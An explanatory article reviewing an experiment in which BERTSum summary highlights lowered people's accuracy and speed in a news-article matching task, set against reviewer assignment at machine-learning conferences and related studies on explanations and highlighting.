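# Why automatic text summaries can slow down and mislead people who match documents

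## What is a matching task, and what is a summary meant to do for the reader?

In a matching task, someone chooses, from several candidate documents, the one that best fits a query document. The query might be a paper that needs a reviewer or a job that needs an applicant. There are usually far too many candidates for anyone to read, so a model compares the query with each one and puts the most similar at the top. A person then looks at some of those and decides. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for keeping the person: a model's mistakes can be serious enough to call for human oversight, and an expert's knowledge can make the match considerably better.

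That person is usually short of time, so when the candidate documents are long, a program that reduces each one to a few sentences seems obviously helpful.

### Peer review, hiring and plagiarism checks

When a conference receives a paper, someone has to find researchers competent to judge it. At large machine-learning conferences, this is the job of an area chair, sometimes called a meta-reviewer, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers. Action editors do much the same at journals. The submitted paper is the query, and the potential reviewers are the candidates. The model compares the submission with the papers each candidate has published.

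The pools are large and growing. NeurIPS, one of the biggest of these conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). ICLR, a similar conference, needed 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting, who wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026).

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 24,661 submissions, 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs, or about fourteen papers per chair if spread evenly. ICML (2026) asked area chairs to check between 8 and 11 February that every paper had four qualified reviewers, which comes to nearly sixty names per chair. It also recommended sorting possible reviewers by the model's score and asked for no more than two substitutions per paper. So a chair looks at the reviewers the software has already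 chosen and glances at the top of a ranked list for someone better, rather than searching the whole pool.

Other venues allow slightly more time. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), which cover the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP, the study of software that handles human language), list a week for this check. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, also gives its action editors a week, in which they must pick at least three reviewers from a pool.

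In hiring, the job listing is the query and the CVs are the candidates. Kim and colleagues report that recruiters in earlier research complained that their search tools returned matches that were too general, so they kept opening profiles further down the results pages, doing some of the work the tools were meant to save them. In plagiarism checks, the reader has to judge which document is closest and also how close the match is. Software marks passages in a suspect text that are identical or similar to passages elsewhere, and a teacher or an ethics board decides whether this amounts to plagiarism and how heavy the penalty should be. Such software still has trouble with paraphrased and translated text.

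### What an affinity score leaves out

The software ranks candidates by their affinity score, a model's measure of how similar each candidate is to the query. Most current systems compute it in two steps. First, a language model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software then takes the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the candidate's vector c, which is q·c / (‖q‖‖c‖). The closer the cosine is to 1, the more similar the two texts are by the model's measure. When the candidates are reviewers, the texts are typically the titles and abstracts of the submission and of the reviewer's past papers (Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers, 2022, *What Factors Should Paper-Reviewer Assignments Rely On?*).

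A single score per candidate is enough to sort the candidates, but it is much less useful to someone who has to choose among those at the top. Kim and colleagues give the example of a paper on a new optimization method for deep learning. Many reviewers work on deep learning and would be plausible matches. One who has also worked on optimization theory would be a better match than one who builds large vision models, and one who has worked on the same type of method might be better still. If two of these reviewers score 0.83 and 0.81, the chair can't tell from the scores which kind of experience each one has.

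Several recent papers object to affinity scores on these grounds. *MERIT* (2026) argues that the usual methods add up the overall overlap between a paper and a reviewer without identifying the expertise the paper most needs. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (2026) argues that reviewer assignment depends on many factors, and that comparing papers with papers often misses the differences that matter. Both papers propose a replacement, so the criticism helps their case. But ACL Rolling Review, which runs such a system, also tells its chairs that the score reflects only a match in content, and that for broad tracks such as "NLP Applications" the automated system "may not be that good".

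Scores can also be wrong. According to *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023), in more than one in ten easy cases, similarity algorithms fail to distinguish a paper that a reviewer is well qualified to judge from one for which the reviewer lacks the background. Sometimes the data are at fault. In their *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) write that only about three-quarters of the reviewers they asked confirmed that their online publication profiles were accurate enough to use for matching. The automatically created profile for "Anna Rogers", the report's first author, originally combined the work of at least three researchers.

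Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers asked the NLP community in late 2021 what area chairs want, and analysed 180 replies, 30 of them from chairs. Of the chairs, 20% found affinity scores "not very useful" or "not useful at all", the worst result for any kind of information in the survey. That is six people, and the researchers acknowledge that people with a grievance are more likely to answer. The chairs also placed affinity scores among the three most useful kinds of information they had, alongside links to reviewers' profiles and reviewers' own bids for papers, so they disagreed about the scores rather than rejecting them.

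There was more agreement on what makes a good match. Chairs, reviewers and authors rated seven factors on a scale where 2 meant "slightly important" and 5 "extremely important". A reviewer's past work on the same task rated highest, at 3.95, while experience with the same method got 3.72. A high affinity score came last, at 1.99. ("Not sure" counted as 0, which lowers the averages, but the order is the same without those answers.) The most valued factors are concrete facts about a reviewer, and about half of the chairs complained that they had too little information of that kind. They had to pick it out from a glance at a list of publications. Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers conclude that chairs want to find the facts relevant to the match quickly and have no great wish to understand how the matching model works.

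The ACL 2023 conference acted on this by giving its chairs the reasons for each match: the shared topics and types of research, the languages, and the titles of the reviewer's most similar papers. Of the area chairs who answered the exit survey, 73.9% rated the feature 3 or 4 out of 4, and chairs found the titles more useful than the numerical scores. We can't tell from these opinions whether the feature helped anyone choose better reviewers.

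### Kinds of summary

A hurried reader can get facts from a list of reasons or from a summary of each candidate, which is a much older idea. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999), a report on a US government trial of summarizing programs, describes summarization as distilling the most important information from a source for particular users and tasks. What is important in a document depends on what the reader is trying to do with it.

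An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive summary is written in new words. A program that writes new sentences can add things that are not in the source, which researchers call hallucination. Kim and colleagues chose extractive summaries for that reason. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, an interview study in which they showed mock-ups of tools to 27 area chairs. One mock-up summarized a paper's reviews, and team members who had been area chairs wanted it to keep the reviewers' original wording. Some venues would not allow abstractive summaries anyway. ICML, for example, barred its 2026 area chairs from using generative AI in their work, so they could not ask a chatbot to summarize a reviewer's papers. Copying protects the reader against invented facts, but the program can still copy the wrong sentences.

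The sentences a summarizer should select depend on whether it has been told what the reader is looking for. A general summary, which Mani and colleagues call "generic", is made without that information. A query-focused summary selects what is relevant to a given query. For example, a reviewer being matched to a submission may have an old paper that trains a vision model and, in its fourth section, develops a new optimization method to do so. A general summarizer will produce the same few sentences about that paper whatever the submission, and they will probably be about vision. Given a submission on optimization, a query-focused summarizer should select from the fourth section.

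A summary can replace the document, so that the reader sees a paragraph instead of several pages, or it can appear inside the document as highlights on the chosen sentences. The same program can pick the same sentences for both, but a reader of the highlights can still see the text around them. Arous and colleagues likewise treated a generated summary and highlighting in context as separate tools.

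A summary that replaces the document gives the reader less text to read, but the reader can't find any fact the program left out. Highlighting keeps the full text, so the reader saves time only by skipping the unmarked parts, and has to decide for each document whether that is safe. Readers who trust the highlights completely are in nearly the same position as those who see only a summary, while readers who don't trust them have to read the whole document and also think about the highlighted sentences.

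Readers in Kim and colleagues' 2023 experiment saw highlights inside full articles, whereas analysts in the 1998 government trial saw summaries in place of the articles. Results for one form may not apply to the other.

### Two ways to judge a summary

An intrinsic evaluation judges a summary by its own qualities, such as whether it reads fluently, covers the main ideas of the source, and resembles a summary that a competent person would have written. Researchers mostly measure this resemblance with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary.

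A task-based, or extrinsic, evaluation measures how well and how fast people do a task with a summary. Mani and colleagues' main question was whether summarization saves time in judging a document's relevance without impairing accuracy. The evaluation has to measure both speed and accuracy because readers can work very fast by guessing.

The two kinds of evaluation can give opposite results. Suppose you are choosing between three hotels and have to bring your dog. A program has summarized each hotel's long description in three sentences, which say that the rooms are clean, the station is near, and breakfast is included. These summaries would do well in an intrinsic evaluation because they are fluent and true, and cover what most guests care about, much as a person's summary would. But only one of the hotels takes dogs, and its page mentions this once, near the bottom. That is the deciding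 detail, a fact that is in the correct candidate and in none of the others. None of the summaries includes it, so they are useless for your choice. You may even be worse off than with no summaries, if they lead you to think you needn't read to the bottom.

Grading the summaries as writing would not have revealed this. Yet Kim and colleagues observe that researchers usually evaluate summaries by ROUGE or by asking people to rate them, and rarely measure how the summaries affect decisions. Ratings measure perceived helpfulness, meaning how useful readers say an aid was, rather than its effect on their accuracy and time. A traveller who booked the wrong hotel after reading summaries may still rate them as helpful.

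Does a summary help someone in a hurry choose between documents faster and more accurately? If not, could anyone have predicted this from a ROUGE score or the reader's own opinion?

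## What happened when readers were given summaries in a matching task?

The summaries made people worse at the task. In the 2023 experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers who had a summary highlighted in each candidate document chose the right document on 36.7% of the hard questions. Readers without highlights chose correctly on 46.6% and spent about seven seconds less on each question.

Ideally, the experiment would have used area chairs choosing real reviewers, but area chairs are hard to recruit, conference software is complicated to work with, and it takes a long time to find out whether an assignment was any good. Kim and colleagues instead built a substitute task that anyone who reads the news could attempt. Participants saw a short summary of a news article (the query) above three full articles (the candidates), and had to pick the article that the summary came from. People had written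 the query summaries, and every participant saw them. They were separate from the automatic summaries that the experiment was testing.

The texts came from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries that researchers often use to train and test summarizing programs. Each candidate's affinity score came from DistilBART, a language model given extra training on the same collection. Participants had three minutes for each question before the next one appeared automatically.

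### Easy and hard questions

For each question, Kim and colleagues took an article and its summary, then added the two other articles in the collection with the highest affinity scores for that summary. Selecting by affinity score makes the articles resemble one another, as it does the reviewers at the top of an area chair's ranked list.

They then picked out two types of question by hand. In the easy ones, the candidates were about different topics or events, so a glance was usually enough. In the hard ones, the candidates shared a topic and differed only in small details. The correct article always had the highest affinity score in the easy questions. In the hard questions, the scores were close together, and the correct article had the highest score only 33.3% of the time, the same rate as choosing at random among three articles.

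In the hard questions, a summary could fit several candidate articles equally well, because news organizations publish several articles about the same event. One query, for example, was about the eruption of Calbuco, a volcano in Chile. The original summary mentioned two eruptions, the depth of the ash, an alert for two towns and a 12-mile exclusion zone. All three candidates covered all of this, so no reader could have told which article was the right one.

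Kim and colleagues solved this by editing the query's summary to include a fact that appeared in the correct article but in neither of the others. In the Calbuco question, the fact was that volcanic flows had made rivers rise and forced thousands of people to leave their homes. A reader who missed this detail in the article had little else to help them choose correctly.

Another question was about Yarmouk, a Palestinian refugee camp in Syria. Its query had three sentences: the head of a UN relief agency will visit the camp on Saturday, militant groups control it, and there has been fighting there since December 2012. The candidates' affinity scores were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72. All three articles describe the militants and the fighting, but only the first mentions the visit. Together they have about a thousand words, which would take roughly four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Nobody could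 read them all carefully within the time limit, so participants had to skim and hope to notice the mention of the visit. This seems a good imitation of how people read in a hurry, which is when a summary ought to be most useful.

### What the five groups saw

Kim and colleagues recruited 275 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Everyone saw the query, the three articles and the affinity scores. The control group saw nothing else, while the other four groups also saw highlights. A different program chose the highlights for each of these four groups.

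One group saw highlights from BERTSum, a summarizing program that Liu and Lapata published in 2019. BERTSum chose three sentences from each article, which were highlighted in a single solid colour within the full text. The highlights were a general extractive summary, since the program wasn't given the query. BERTSum was a strong choice for the time. It had state-of-the-art results on the CNN/DailyMail collection, and the version in the experiment had extra training on that collection, so it was summarizing the kind of article it was best trained to handle.

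A second group saw highlights from SHAP, a program that marks the words that affected a model's output. The last two groups saw highlights that depended on the query, made by two programs that Kim and colleagues designed. Co-occurrence highlighted sentences that shared wording with the query, and Semantic highlighted sentences with a similar meaning.

The instructions explained what the highlights meant and how participants might use them. Participants then answered two practice questions with no time limit and saw the right answers and the reasons for them. They are therefore unlikely to have done badly because they didn't know what the colours were for.

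Each participant answered 4 easy and 12 hard questions in random order, in one sitting. Two more questions checked whether people were paying attention. Four people failed at least one, which left 271 participants.

The pay rewarded both speed and accuracy. Participants received $3.15 for taking part, plus a bonus for each correct answer they gave within two minutes. The bonus was 50% of the base pay for that question if they answered within 30 seconds, 40% within a minute, 30% within 90 seconds and 20% within two minutes.

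The base pay works out to about 20 cents for each of the 16 questions. Taking 50 seconds over a question instead of 25 cost a participant about two cents, while a wrong answer cost the whole bonus of up to ten cents. In principle, this favours care over haste. But the sums are small, and people who do many such tasks for money also gain by finishing early, so the bonus probably reproduced an area chair's hurry better than their sense of responsibility.

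### The plan for the analysis

Kim and colleagues pre-registered the study by filing their hypotheses publicly in advance. Pre-registration prevents researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards and presenting it as what they had been looking for. They filed four hypotheses, one for each kind of highlight. Each stated that readers shown that kind would have the same average accuracy on hard questions as the control group. The tests were two-sided, so they could detect harm as well as benefit.

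Kim and colleagues chose the number of participants using a power analysis, which calculates how large a study must be to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Using data from a smaller pilot study, they simulated the experiment many times with groups of different sizes. They found that 55 people per group would give them a better than 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in accuracy, if one existed. That difference corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.5, or half a standard deviation of the participants' individual accuracies. They would probably not have detected an effect half as large.

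Kim and colleagues compared each group with the control group using a permutation test. The test pools the accuracies of the people in both groups, shuffles them into two new groups at random, and records the difference between the new averages. After many shuffles, the p-value is the proportion that produced a difference at least as large as the real one, which shows how often chance alone would do so. Because each of the four comparisons could produce a false alarm, they applied the Šidák correction, which keeps the overall risk of any false alarm at 5%.

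### Accuracy

On the hard questions, two of the four kinds of highlight helped readers and two hindered them, and all four effects were statistically significant. The table gives the values that Kim and colleagues report, or only the direction of the effect where they show the result just in a chart.

| What readers saw | Accuracy, hard questions | p-value against control | Seconds per hard question | Seconds per easy question |
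|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights (control) | 46.6% | | 41.7 | 34.4 |
| Summary highlights (BERTSum) | 36.7% | 0.0056 | 48.9 | 36.0 |
| SHAP highlights | 35.2% | 0.0016 | less than control | less than control |
| Co-occurrence highlights | higher than control | 0.0030 | less than control | less than control |
| Semantic highlights | 58.6% | 0.0030 | 32.9 | 26.6 |

Out of 12 hard questions, people in the control group got an average of 5.6 right, and people with summary highlights got 4.4. Kim and colleagues compare these results with a hypothetical person who reads nothing and always clicks on the highest affinity score. That person would get 4 right. The people with summaries spent 49 seconds on each question and did barely better.

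A simple model, which is not in the paper, makes the size of the loss clearer. It assumes that a reader either finds the answer or falls back on a guess or the top score, and that each of these fallbacks is right a third of the time. If k is the share of questions on which the reader finds the answer, the accuracy a is k + (1 − k)/3, so k = (3a − 1)/2. By this formula, the control group found the answer to about 20% of the hard questions, the group with Semantic highlights to about 38%, and the group with summary highlights to only 5%. The model is crude, because some readers presumably found what looked like good evidence for the wrong article and would have done better to guess. Even so, the gap of ten percentage points between the control group and the group with summary highlights was probably most of what the control group had gained by reading.

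Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval for the ten-point difference between the groups, but the p-value implies a rough 95% interval of 3 to 17 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these highlights did harm, but much weaker evidence of how much harm they did.

The harm the summaries did is also surprising, because their readers had the same articles, scores and three minutes as the control group. If the summaries had merely been useless, these readers should have done about as well. BERTSum's highlights for the Calbuco article left out the sentence about the rivers, but readers could still see it in the article.

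On the easy questions, the highlights made no visible difference to accuracy. People in every group got nearly all of them right, though they did slightly worse than if they had always chosen the option with the top affinity score, which was never wrong. Kim and colleagues did not test these results for significance, but they note that the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The easy questions were not part of the registered plan, and including them would have required a larger and more expensive study. Because accuracy was already so high, no aid could have improved it much, so we can learn little from these questions about which highlights are better. Kim and colleagues suggest that a practical tool might first work out whether a match is difficult, then decide whether to show the reader anything beyond the scores.

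### Time

People with summary highlights took 17% longer on the hard questions than people with no highlights, or about a minute and a half more over all twelve. On the easy questions, the difference was under two seconds. Semantic highlights cut the average time by about a fifth on both types of question.

The differences in time are less certain than the differences in accuracy. The registered hypotheses covered only accuracy on hard questions, and Kim and colleagues report no significance test for the times. Perhaps another 55 readers given summaries would have taken no longer than the control group. Even so, the experiment provides no sign that the summaries saved time, which is the main reason for providing them.

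The three-minute limit does not seem to have cut many people off. Readers in every group took well under a minute on average to answer, so most stopped when they felt sure enough or no longer thought it worth continuing.

One way to combine speed and accuracy is to ask how many hard questions a reader answers correctly per minute. Kim and colleagues do not report this rate, but dividing their average accuracy by their average time gives an estimate:

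- **No highlights:** 0.466 ÷ 41.7 × 60 ≈ 0.67 correct answers per minute
- **Summary highlights:** 0.367 ÷ 48.9 × 60 ≈ 0.45
- **Semantic highlights:** 0.586 ÷ 32.9 × 60 ≈ 1.07

Readers with summaries gave about a third fewer correct answers per minute than readers with no highlights, and less than half as many as readers with Semantic highlights. This rate would be misleading on its own, since someone who clicked at random every two seconds would get ten correct answers per minute. But readers with summaries were both slower and less accurate than readers with no highlights, so the rate doesn't hide a trade-off between speed and accuracy in that comparison. This is why Kim and colleagues consider BERTSum the least effective aid they tested, even though the SHAP group, which finished sooner, was slightly less accurate.

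### Explaining the score instead

Affinity scores come without reasons, which may make them hard for people to use. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, supplies reasons by giving each word in the text a number for its contribution to the model's output. The number is roughly an estimate of how the output would change if the word were missing, averaged over many combinations of the other words. In the experiment, words that raised the affinity score appeared in cyan and words that lowered it in pink, with darker shades for larger effects.

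Kim and colleagues chose SHAP from three well-known methods of this type. They compared each method's numbers with numbers assigned at random, and SHAP's differed the most, at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.64 for each of the other two. This is a reasonable way to rule out a method that produces noise, but it can't show that the chosen method will help anyone. The SHAP group had the lowest accuracy of any group, 35.2%.

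A word can affect the score without being evidence for the match. In the Calbuco question, the word "volcano" might well raise the affinity scores of all three articles. Highlighting it would correctly show how the model reached its score but wouldn't help the reader choose among them. The rising rivers matter far more to the reader, but SHAP's highlights did not visibly mark them either.

The explanation may hinder readers when the model is wrong. On two-thirds of the hard questions, the article with the highest score was a wrong answer, and its highlights showed readers what had made it score so well. Kim and colleagues describe this as closer to a justification of the mistake. They also cite earlier experiments on other language tasks, in which people did worse with explanations than without them when the model's prediction was wrong. Showing fewer highlights might have done less harm.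 The SHAP group was the most likely to complain of too many, and Kim and colleagues had used the program's default output without trimming it.

Research with other tasks makes the SHAP result fairly easy to believe. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), by two members of the team, describes a related study at Feedzai, a company that detects financial fraud. Professional fraud analysts judged real past transactions using a model's score. None of three popular explanation methods, including SHAP, improved their decisions compared with the score alone. Unlike the news experiment, this study used experts and real cases, although Kim and colleagues note that the evidence on explanations in fraud detection is mixed.

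Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, asked people to check legal claims against a contract, which also involves searching a long document for the relevant passage. Giving them a model's predictions, with or without explanations, did not make them faster while keeping their decisions as good.

### How far the result reaches

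The experiment tested one summarizing program, BERTSum, from 2019, with its default settings and three sentences per article. We can't infer from it how people would do with summaries from a current language model, which can write in its own words and follow instructions about what the reader is looking for. No group saw three sentences chosen at random or by a careful human editor. Either comparison would have helped show whether the harm came from BERTSum's particular choices or from having any general highlights on the page.

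The experiment also did not test summaries that replace the articles. People reading nine sentences instead of a thousand words would almost certainly have been faster, and might have been even less accurate.

The participants were crowdworkers reading about events in which they had no stake. An area chair knows the field, may know some of the reviewers personally, and has to deal with the consequences of a bad choice, so might be better at ignoring a poor highlight. But expertise didn't make explanations useful to the fraud analysts, so relying on it would be unwise.

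The task itself raises a more serious doubt. Each query was a summary of the correct article, so the two were unusually closely related. A submitted paper is not a summary of anything its reviewer has written. Every question also had exactly one right answer, while a paper may have four suitable reviewers or none. Kim and colleagues propose allowing several right answers, or none, in future versions.

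They also edited queries where necessary so that each hard question had a deciding detail, which suits an aid that compares the query with the candidates sentence by sentence. Since they designed both the task and the two aids that did well on it, the size of the benefit from Semantic highlights may not carry over to other settings. This objection applies less to the harm from the summaries. A general summary would often be no help when the answer depends on one detail, but that doesn't explain why readers with a summary would do worse than readers without one.

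Also, three-quarters of the questions were hard. If most matches in a real conference are easy, the average loss from such highlights would be much smaller than ten points, but it would still occur in the cases where the chair's judgement matters most.

Kim and colleagues recommend the news task as a first test for promising aids, and say the methods need further experiments before anyone uses them in areas such as hiring.

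### Later research

In April 2023, Chen and Talwalkar wrote that the team planned to test its own highlighting method in more realistic peer-review settings. By July, when the journal version of the paper appeared, Kim and colleagues had built R2P2, a tool that shows an area chair the sentences in a reviewer's past abstracts that are most similar to the submission. A few colleagues tried it by rating five paper-reviewer pairings. They generally liked it, especially seeing the titles of the reviewer's most relevant papers. The trial had no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues left a controlled study with experts as a next step.

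Neither such a study nor a replication of the original experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. The finding that summary highlights harm people's performance in a matching task therefore rests on one comparison between two groups of about 54 people each.

*Who is a Better Matchmaker?* (Xi, Pi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by Nihar Shah of the original team, studied a related task, the assignment of judges to start-up companies in a Harvard competition. The judges rated how well they had been matched, without knowing whether a person or an algorithm had done the matching. Over 309 pairings, the algorithm's matches averaged 3.90 out of 5 and the human ones 3.94, a difference that was not statistically significant. The algorithm needed several hours for work that had previously taken a full week. But the study compared a person with a program, so it doesn't show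 what would help a person who still has to choose.

*Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) tests summaries that Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote to replace full web pages. But its participants judged whether claims were true and did not have to tell similar documents apart.

The closest parallel comes from research on highlights. In *HoT* (2025), people checked a chatbot's answers, some of which had their supporting facts highlighted. The highlights made people about 15 seconds faster, but also more inclined to believe an answer was right. The same paper cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved people time and effort when classifying texts, and poor ones made them less accurate. This agrees with the news experiment, where accuracy rose or fell depending on which sentences were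 highlighted.

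## Why did the summaries lower accuracy and add time?

The most likely explanation is that BERTSum highlighted facts that all three articles shared, while the right answer depended on a fact found in only one. Readers who relied on the highlights missed that fact, and readers who doubted them had to search the rest of the text anyway. BERTSum's focus on shared facts follows from how the program works, and the Calbuco question is a clear example. The account of how readers used the highlights is an inference, because Kim and colleagues recorded people's answers, response times and survey replies, but not where they looked.

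### How BERTSum picks three sentences

Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, built the program on BERT, a language model that turns words into vectors. It handles a news article in five steps:

1. It splits the article into sentences and puts a marker at the start of each.
2. BERT processes the text and produces a vector for every word and every marker. The vector at a marker represents its sentence. BERT processes all the words together, so this vector also reflects the surrounding text.
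3. Two further layers combine information from all the sentence vectors, so that a sentence's score can depend on the rest of the article.
4. A final layer turns each sentence's vector h into a score, σ(Wh + b). W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. The program ranks the sentences by score and takes the top three, skipping any sentence that shares a run of three words with one it has already taken.

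BERTSum's training determines which sentences score highly. The human summaries in the CNN/DailyMail collection consist of about four short bullet points in new words, so they don't show directly which of an article's sentences an extractive program should copy. To work this out, Liu and Lapata used a simple procedure that builds up a set of sentences from the article, choosing them to get the highest ROUGE-2 score it can. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of words that the set shares with the human summary. *Fine-tune BERT for Extractive Summarization* (Liu, 2019), an earlier paper on the same program, explains that sentences in the set get the label 1 and all the others get 0. Training then adjusts BERTSum until its scores are close to these labels. A high score therefore means that a sentence resembles those that share wording with human summaries.

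BERTSum doesn't use the query or the other candidates when it summarizes an article, so it picks the same three sentences whatever the reader is looking for. Its training also doesn't reward picking sentences that set the article apart from similar ones.

Liu and Lapata's program cuts off each article after 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so it never scores details that come later. CNN articles in the collection average about 760 words, so the program misses at least the last third of a typical one. The three Yarmouk articles were short enough to fit, but if the version in the experiment kept this limit, its summaries could not include a deciding detail near the end of a long article.

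BERTSum also loses many of the facts it was trained to keep. Liu and Lapata had people read only a program's summary of an article, then answer questions from earlier studies about the facts in a human summary. People scored 58.9 out of 100 with BERTSum's summaries, compared with 42.5 when they read the first three sentences of each article instead. The questions covered only facts that a person had thought important enough to include in a summary, and other facts would presumably survive less often.

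### The sentence about the rivers

The deciding detail in the Calbuco question was a fact of that kind. BERTSum did not highlight the sentence in the correct article reporting that 2,000 more residents of Chamiza were leaving because volcanic flows had raised the rivers.

Even a BERTSum that reproduced its training labels without error would probably have missed the sentence about the rivers, so missing it was not a malfunction. The labels reward overlap with the human summary, and the person who summarized the article had left the rivers out, which is why Kim and colleagues could use them as an addition. The sentence would therefore probably have had the label 0.

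The same is true of every question where Kim and colleagues had to add the deciding detail, although they don't report how many there were. This makes the test hard on general summaries, but real-life matching can be hard on them too. For example, a reviewer's vision paper may develop an optimization method in its fourth section without mentioning it in the abstract.

A general summary sometimes includes the deciding detail. In the Yarmouk question, that detail was the UN official's visit, which is the main news of the correct article and appears in its first sentence, so any reasonable summary should include it. General summaries can therefore be enough to identify the right article when the candidates differ in their main point, but are likely to fail when they differ only in a minor detail.

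A ranked list tends to produce the second situation. The software puts candidates at the top because they resemble the query, so they also resemble one another. They are alike mostly in their main subject, which is what a general summary describes. As the software gets better at narrowing down the list, a general summary can help less with the candidates that remain.

A fact helps a reader pick the correct article only if some of the articles lack it. Before reading anything, and ignoring the affinity scores, a reader should give each of the three articles a one-in-three chance of being correct. Finding the red alert in one article doesn't change this, because the alert is in the other two as well. The same is true of the two eruptions, the ash and the exclusion zone, which are in all three articles. Finding the rivers in one article, however, is enough to identify it as the correct one.

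Failing to find a fact can also be useful, but only after a proper search. A reader who finds no mention of the rivers in a whole article can rule it out, but one who has read only the highlights can't, because the program may have left out the sentence that mentions them. Let r be the probability that the highlights include the deciding detail when the article contains it. If one article's highlights don't mention the rivers, the chance that it is the correct article falls from 1/3 to (1 − r)/(3 − r). If r is 0.9, the chance drops to about 5%, and the reader can safely move on. If r is 0.2, it is still 29%, so the reader has learned almost nothing.

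Readers had no way to know r, and Kim and colleagues do not report how often BERTSum highlighted the deciding detail across the twelve hard questions. This is an important gap that a simple count could fill without new participants. Three sentences highlighted at random in an article as long as the Yarmouk ones would include a given sentence about one time in five. If BERTSum did no better, readers who assumed its highlights were complete were badly wrong.

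### Two ways to lose ten points

This explains why the highlights didn't help, but to explain why people did worse with them than without them, we have to consider what the readers did.

In the previous section's simple model of guessing, k is the share of questions on which a reader finds the deciding detail. We estimated it at about 20% for the control group and 5% for readers with summary highlights, which suggests that the highlights drew people away from the sentence they needed.

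But the highlights may have misled some readers rather than leaving them to guess. Suppose a wrong article's highlights cover the two eruptions and the red alert, which are both in the query, while the correct article's highlights cover the ash and the evacuation of animals. Someone who compares the highlights with the query will prefer the wrong article, and may feel quite sure of the choice.

To allow for this, let m be the share of questions on which something convinces the reader that a wrong article is right. The reader guesses on the remaining questions, so accuracy becomes k + (1 − k − m)/3, or (1 + 2k − m)/3. Suppose that nobody in the control group was misled, and that readers with summary highlights found the deciding detail as often as the control group did, on 20% of questions. These readers' accuracy of 36.7% would then mean that they were misled on about 30% of questions.

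So the same ten-point loss could come from overlooked details, false leads, or both. The model is only an illustration, and we can't tell from the accuracies alone which of these happened. The cause would matter to a designer, because warning readers that the highlights are incomplete might be enough if they overlook details, but the highlights themselves need to change if they draw readers to the wrong articles.

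### Where skimming readers look

Eye-tracking research makes it plausible that readers overlooked details, because people who skim depend heavily on visual marks. *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* (Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people read Wikipedia pages with some words in blue, as links. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones, a sign that they are fully processing the words. People who read the pages carefully did this for all words, while those who skimmed did it only for the links.

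Marks also affect what readers consider important. When Jayes and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of each sentence in a passage, people gave lower ratings to sentences without links. They also cite a study in which asterisks made less important text seem more important. Someone skimming the Calbuco article could easily have assumed that the highlighted sentences were the important ones and barely read the sentence about the rivers.

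Highlights draw the eye whether or not the marked text is important. In a 2007 study by Chi and colleagues, about half of readers' fixations (the moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell on highlighted areas, according to *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024). But in a 2017 study by Yeari and colleagues, readers also gave more attention to important passages that had no highlighting.

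We can use the figure of one half for a rough estimate. In a 16-sentence article with three highlighted sentences, the other thirteen make up about 80% of the text. If they get only 50% of the reader's attention, each gets about three-fifths of what it would get on a plain page. If the chance of finding the deciding detail fell in proportion, k would drop from 20% to about 12%, and accuracy would fall by five points, half of the loss in the experiment. The 50% figure comes from a study with different texts and a different kind of highlighting, so this estimate shows only that distraction could plausibly account for much of the harm.

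The newer evidence is thin. Huth and colleagues had 12 people read short texts about animals and then answer a question about each from memory. Highlighting about half of the facts made no significant difference to reading time or accuracy, although readers felt significantly more rushed. Twelve people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and remembering facts about animals is very different from choosing between similar documents. There seems to be no eye-tracking study of a matching task with summary highlights.

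### Good and bad highlights

The most relevant experiments on highlight quality had over two thousand participants and also tested BERTSum. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to answer a yes-or-no question about each text they read. Two of the three sets of texts were abstracts of scientific papers. For one set, the question was whether the study involved older adults, and for the other, whether it involved technology for online social interaction. The third set was Amazon reviews, and workers had to say whether the product was a book.

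Ramírez and colleagues first collected highlights from other crowdworkers and sorted them by quality. Good highlights contained enough information for the right decision, and suboptimal ones could help, though better passages were available. Neutral highlights gave no information either way, and bad ones could lead a reader to the wrong answer. The researchers then tested conditions in which none, a third, two-thirds or all of the texts had useful (good or suboptimal) highlights. A control group saw plain text.

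Useful highlights saved time but did not make people significantly more accurate. When all the highlights were useful, the median time to judge an Amazon review fell from 15.6 seconds to 9.5, and accuracy stayed at 94%. In a second experiment, people judged long abstracts, six to a page, and 83% of the abstracts had useful highlights. The median time fell from 23.4 seconds to 13.1, and accuracy was 67% with or without highlights.

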